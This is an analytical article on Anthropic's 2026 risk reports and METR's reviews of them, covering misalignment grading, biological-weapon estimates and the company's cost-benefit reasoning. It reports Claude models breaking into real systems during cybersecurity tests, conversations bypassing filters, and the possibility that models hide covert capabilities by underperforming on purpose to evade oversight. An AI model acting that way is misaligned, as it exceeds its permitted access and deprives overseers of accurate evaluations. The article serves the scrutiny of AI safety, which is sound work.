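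Cyberattacks are not among the four threats either, although officials had cited Claude Fable 5's cyber abilities to justify its withdrawal in June. Zvi Mowshowitz finds this odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long commentary on the August report. He understands the argument that cyberattacks are not catastrophic enough by themselves, but thinks Anthropic has to deal with them in practice. The omission is consistent with the policy's definition of catastrophe, but a company that leaves out cyberattacks has not assessed all the serious risks of its models.

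The definition of the misalignment threat also seems to have narrowed. The February version included innocent mistakes by an AI in an especially high-stakes situation. According to Mowshowitz, the August version excludes "honest mistakes" and careless code. The grade still rose, and it might have risen further under the old definition.

Anthropic assesses absolute as well as marginal risk. In the February report, it defines absolute risk as the risk the world would face if every developer had models and practices like Anthropic's. This measure is useful because a company cannot make its own risk look smaller by comparing itself with a careless rival.

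Anthropic's previous policy committed it to keep the absolute risk from its models at an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Version 3 drops that commitment. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace of AI development. It still promises to acknowledge when absolute risk is high, but high absolute risk alone would no longer require it to pause.

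### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic raised its grade for misalignment because of the incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). In a later assessment of Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic attributed the change to being less certain, after those incidents, that the risk was very low. Mowshowitz notes that the company believed its arguments probably still supported "very low".

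He also points out that "very low" would have contradicted another part of the report. Anthropic separately grades the risk from misalignment that somebody creates on purpose, such as by planting harmful training data, as "low". The total risk cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so the overall grade had to be at least "low" regardless of the cybersecurity test results.

Numbers would make this kind of conflict obvious. Mowshowitz would be inclined to call the risk "medium", though he does not think "very low", "low" and "medium" have strict definitions. Without definitions, it is hard to tell whether he and Anthropic disagree about the chance of a catastrophe or only about what to call it.

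### Chance, harm and the share left unmitigated

The August report breaks down the risk from misalignment more carefully than the grades suggest. It defines this risk as the catastrophic harm to be expected after safeguards, and divides it by kind of misalignment:

expected harm = sum over kinds of misalignment of (chance that it occurs × harm if it does × share of the harm left unmitigated)

The formula is true by definition, so any doubt concerns the values that go into it. Anthropic fills these in with words.

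| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it occurs | Harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Already observed | Low | Likely |
| Unknown and severe, across many situations | Very unlikely | No separate grade | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and severe, only in particular situations | Combined with harm | Low, allowing for the chance | Likely |

Anthropic's assessment of known misalignment relies the most on measurement. The company can count how often a model misbehaves in a test, and it has searched its records for other incidents like the break-ins. For unknown misalignment, it has to judge how likely its tests are to have missed something, how much harm that would do and whether staff would stop it in time. Mowshowitz finds the arguments about misalignment in particular situations especially weak because they are based mostly on the company's experience with its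 models.

Much of this depends on a further claim that the models are unlikely to have strong "covert capabilities", meaning the ability to evade the company's oversight. The models did badly in tests that required them to hide their reasoning or actions, which gives the claim some support. But a model that was good at hiding its abilities might do badly on purpose. Anthropic acknowledges that it could be wrong about covert capabilities, and that several of its other claims would then fail.

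Finding no signs of misalignment is strong evidence against it only if the methods used would probably have detected it. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model has a 5% chance of being seriously misaligned in some hidden way, and the company looks for signs and finds none. If its methods would detect nine such cases in ten, the chance falls to about 0.5%. If they would detect only three in ten, it falls to about 3.6%.

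Mowshowitz cites the same cybersecurity tests as a reason to doubt that Anthropic would notice. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 141,000 test transcripts in which Claude might have been able to reach the internet. The company searched only after similar events at OpenAI had come to light, and it missed some transcripts, including those of a fourth incident.

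Verbal probabilities are also hard to multiply. "Very unlikely" could reasonably mean 0.1% or 5%, and safeguards that are "somewhat likely" to prevent a harm might fail 30% or 50% of the time. Suppose a hidden misalignment would kill a million people unless safeguards stopped it. Anthropic's wording would then fit an expected death toll of 300 (0.1% × 30% × 1,000,000) or 25,000 (5% × 50% × 1,000,000).

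### A range of 400 to one

Anthropic does give some numbers for new kinds of biological weapon. Mowshowitz reports its estimates as a 1–10% chance that any one well-resourced group or state tries to develop such a weapon, a 1–10% chance that an attempt succeeds, and a 5–20% chance per decade that somebody then uses the weapon or releases it by accident. The totals range from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which is exactly what multiplying the three ranges gives if there are ten such groups.

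The company also points out that a 1% yearly chance of an event as damaging as Covid-19 could mean hundreds of billions of dollars in expected damage, and it thinks a new weapon could do at least ten times as much damage. If the first figure is $200 billion, a weapon ten times as damaging as Covid-19 would cause an expected loss of between $1 billion and $400 billion a year.

These figures seem to describe the whole threat, not only the part that Claude adds. If Claude were responsible for a tenth of it, its share of the loss would be between $100 million and $40 billion a year. Chances of 1 in 50 and 1 in 20,000 per decade could both be called low, but they would affect a judgement of costs and benefits very differently. Mowshowitz thinks even the upper estimate is too low, mainly because he considers a weapon, once it exists, much more likely to be used or released than the estimate assumes.

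The policy's thresholds mostly describe what a model can do, so they do not link its capabilities to expected harm. SaferAI's researchers found the same weakness in AI companies' thresholds generally.

### Benefits without units

The August report has a section on the benefits of Anthropic's position as a leading AI company. Mowshowitz lists its main points:

- Anthropic delayed the general release of Claude Mythos Preview and gave defenders access first, through Project Glasswing.
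- It refused to allow certain uses of its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons.
- It supported some AI safety laws and opposed federal legislation that would override state laws.
- It develops safeguards, studies alignment and the welfare of models, and publishes what it learns about risk.
- It studies the effects of AI on jobs and promotes especially beneficial uses of its models.

Anthropic does not quantify any of these benefits, in money, lives or anything else. Most of them come from having Anthropic among the leading developers, rather than from people using Claude. The time Claude saves a programmer or the help it gives a student plays little part in the assessment. Anthropic is presumably comparing its position with a world in which other companies build the most advanced models and it does not.

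The comparison is legitimate, but it requires a comparable estimate of harm. Anthropic accepts that its work speeds up AI development elsewhere. Competitors train models on Claude's outputs or use Claude in their own research, and Anthropic's success attracts investment to the field. Estimating the net effect of Anthropic's presence in the industry would require weighing this acceleration against the benefits listed above. The report discusses both but does not measure them on a common scale.

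Anthropic also treats jobs unevenly. It counts its research on job losses as a benefit but does not include job losses among the four threats.

In its February report, Anthropic nevertheless concludes that its continued development of AI passes a "societal cost-benefit test", because it believes that the risks are low for each priority threat and that the work keeps the company in a position to do potentially beneficial things.

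This argument works only if the risks are low compared with the benefits, and Anthropic has not estimated the benefits or weighed them against the risks. If the risks were negligible, any real benefit would outweigh them. But a low chance of an enormous harm can still mean a large expected harm, as the figures for biological weapons show.

The reasoning is hardest to apply to a model Anthropic called Model 2. In August this was probably the company's most capable model, and the company had no plans to release it. The public bears some of the risk from it without being able to use it, so its benefits have to come from what Anthropic does with it, such as safety research or better products later.

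### What outside reviewers concluded

METR has reviewed parts of both reports. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was probably low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

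This agreement is only partly reassuring, because limited capabilities are temporary. The argument that a model is safe because it cannot carry out a complex sabotage unnoticed fails for a successor that can. Under Anthropic's policy, a developer can rely heavily on capability limits at first, but is expected to provide other evidence, such as proof that models are not inclined to deceive, as the risk becomes harder to rule out. According to METR, that other evidence was not yet strong enough.

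The October review was fairly lightweight. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and the company could veto their review or redact any part of it. It made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the company's checks. But the reviewers saw examples that the public version left out, which gave them a lower opinion of Anthropic's monitoring than the public evidence would have.

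METR had much more access for its assessment of automated research in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold, the doubling in the pace of progress. Anthropic had concluded that they had not, but with less confidence than before, partly because its most concrete tests had become too easy to measure further improvement, as Webull reported.

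Anthropic had revised this threshold on July 8, a week before the report's coverage ended. Under the new wording, the threshold is not crossed if AI greatly speeds up research while other factors slow progress by as much. The company's reason is sensible, since it wants to detect runaway acceleration, and progress might continue at its usual pace when these effects offset each other. But Mowshowitz expects AI companies to change or ignore a threshold when crossing it seems harmless. He would rather they kept to it even then, because a company under pressure to release a model will be good at finding reasons for an exception.

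The decision about this threshold also affects whether Anthropic must get an outside review. The policy requires one only if a model has crossed the threshold and Anthropic has redacted so much that readers cannot meaningfully assess the conclusions. Anthropic therefore judges for itself whether a review is required. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for one at any time, but had not done so for the August report. METR reviewed that report even though the policy did not require it.

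### Who can check the company's judgement

Outsiders could not have written most of the August report. Only Anthropic knew that contractors' conversations had bypassed its filters or that Model 2 existed, and it did not have to disclose much of this. Mowshowitz, who rejects several of the safety arguments, is "a big fan" of the report because it reveals embarrassing mistakes. Reading it also made him slightly less confident that the risk was low, because he had expected better arguments. The report is more useful than a simple assurance of safety because readers can find reasons in it to doubt its conclusion.

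Publishing an argument also lets critics correct specific points. In its updated review, METR objected that the February report did not account for how much AI could accelerate research before automating it completely. The August report covers acceleration as well as full automation.

A model's public release is a poor time to check for misalignment if the company's staff have already been using the model for weeks. In a progress report from June, METR (2026) considers periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising for this kind of risk than the usual assessment of one model at release.

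The obvious objection is that Anthropic benefits from a favourable verdict. Its chief executive makes the final decision on whether the risk assessment is adequate, and concluding that the company should stop would be very expensive. Anthropic also chose the four threats and wrote the eight pathways by which it thinks misalignment could lead to catastrophe. Mowshowitz argues that good answers on all eight pathways would be reassuring about other dangers only if Anthropic had not prepared its defences with the same eight in mind.

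Outsiders can test some of the narrower claims, such as whether a model can hide its reasoning, but it is hard to see what could disprove an overall grade of "low". A year without a catastrophe would fit "very low", "low" or "medium". Anthropic could make its grades more informative by giving even a rough probability range for each, as it has done for one part of the biological threat.

Secrecy also limits outside checks. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping other AI developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern but also serves its commercial interests. Readers have to trust METR's interpretation of the redacted evidence, much of which METR found ambiguous.

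The closest equivalent for other leading developers seems to be another METR project, the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Google, Meta and OpenAI took part alongside Anthropic in this pilot assessment of the AI agents they use internally. With a few stated exceptions, METR's conclusions did not depend on important information that it had to leave out of the report. Because one outside organisation examined all four companies, no company chose which threat to assess or graded itself. But the project covered only the risk that AI agents might escape their developers' control, so it does not show how Google, Meta or OpenAI would judge the total risk of their models, or whether they think the benefits outweigh it.
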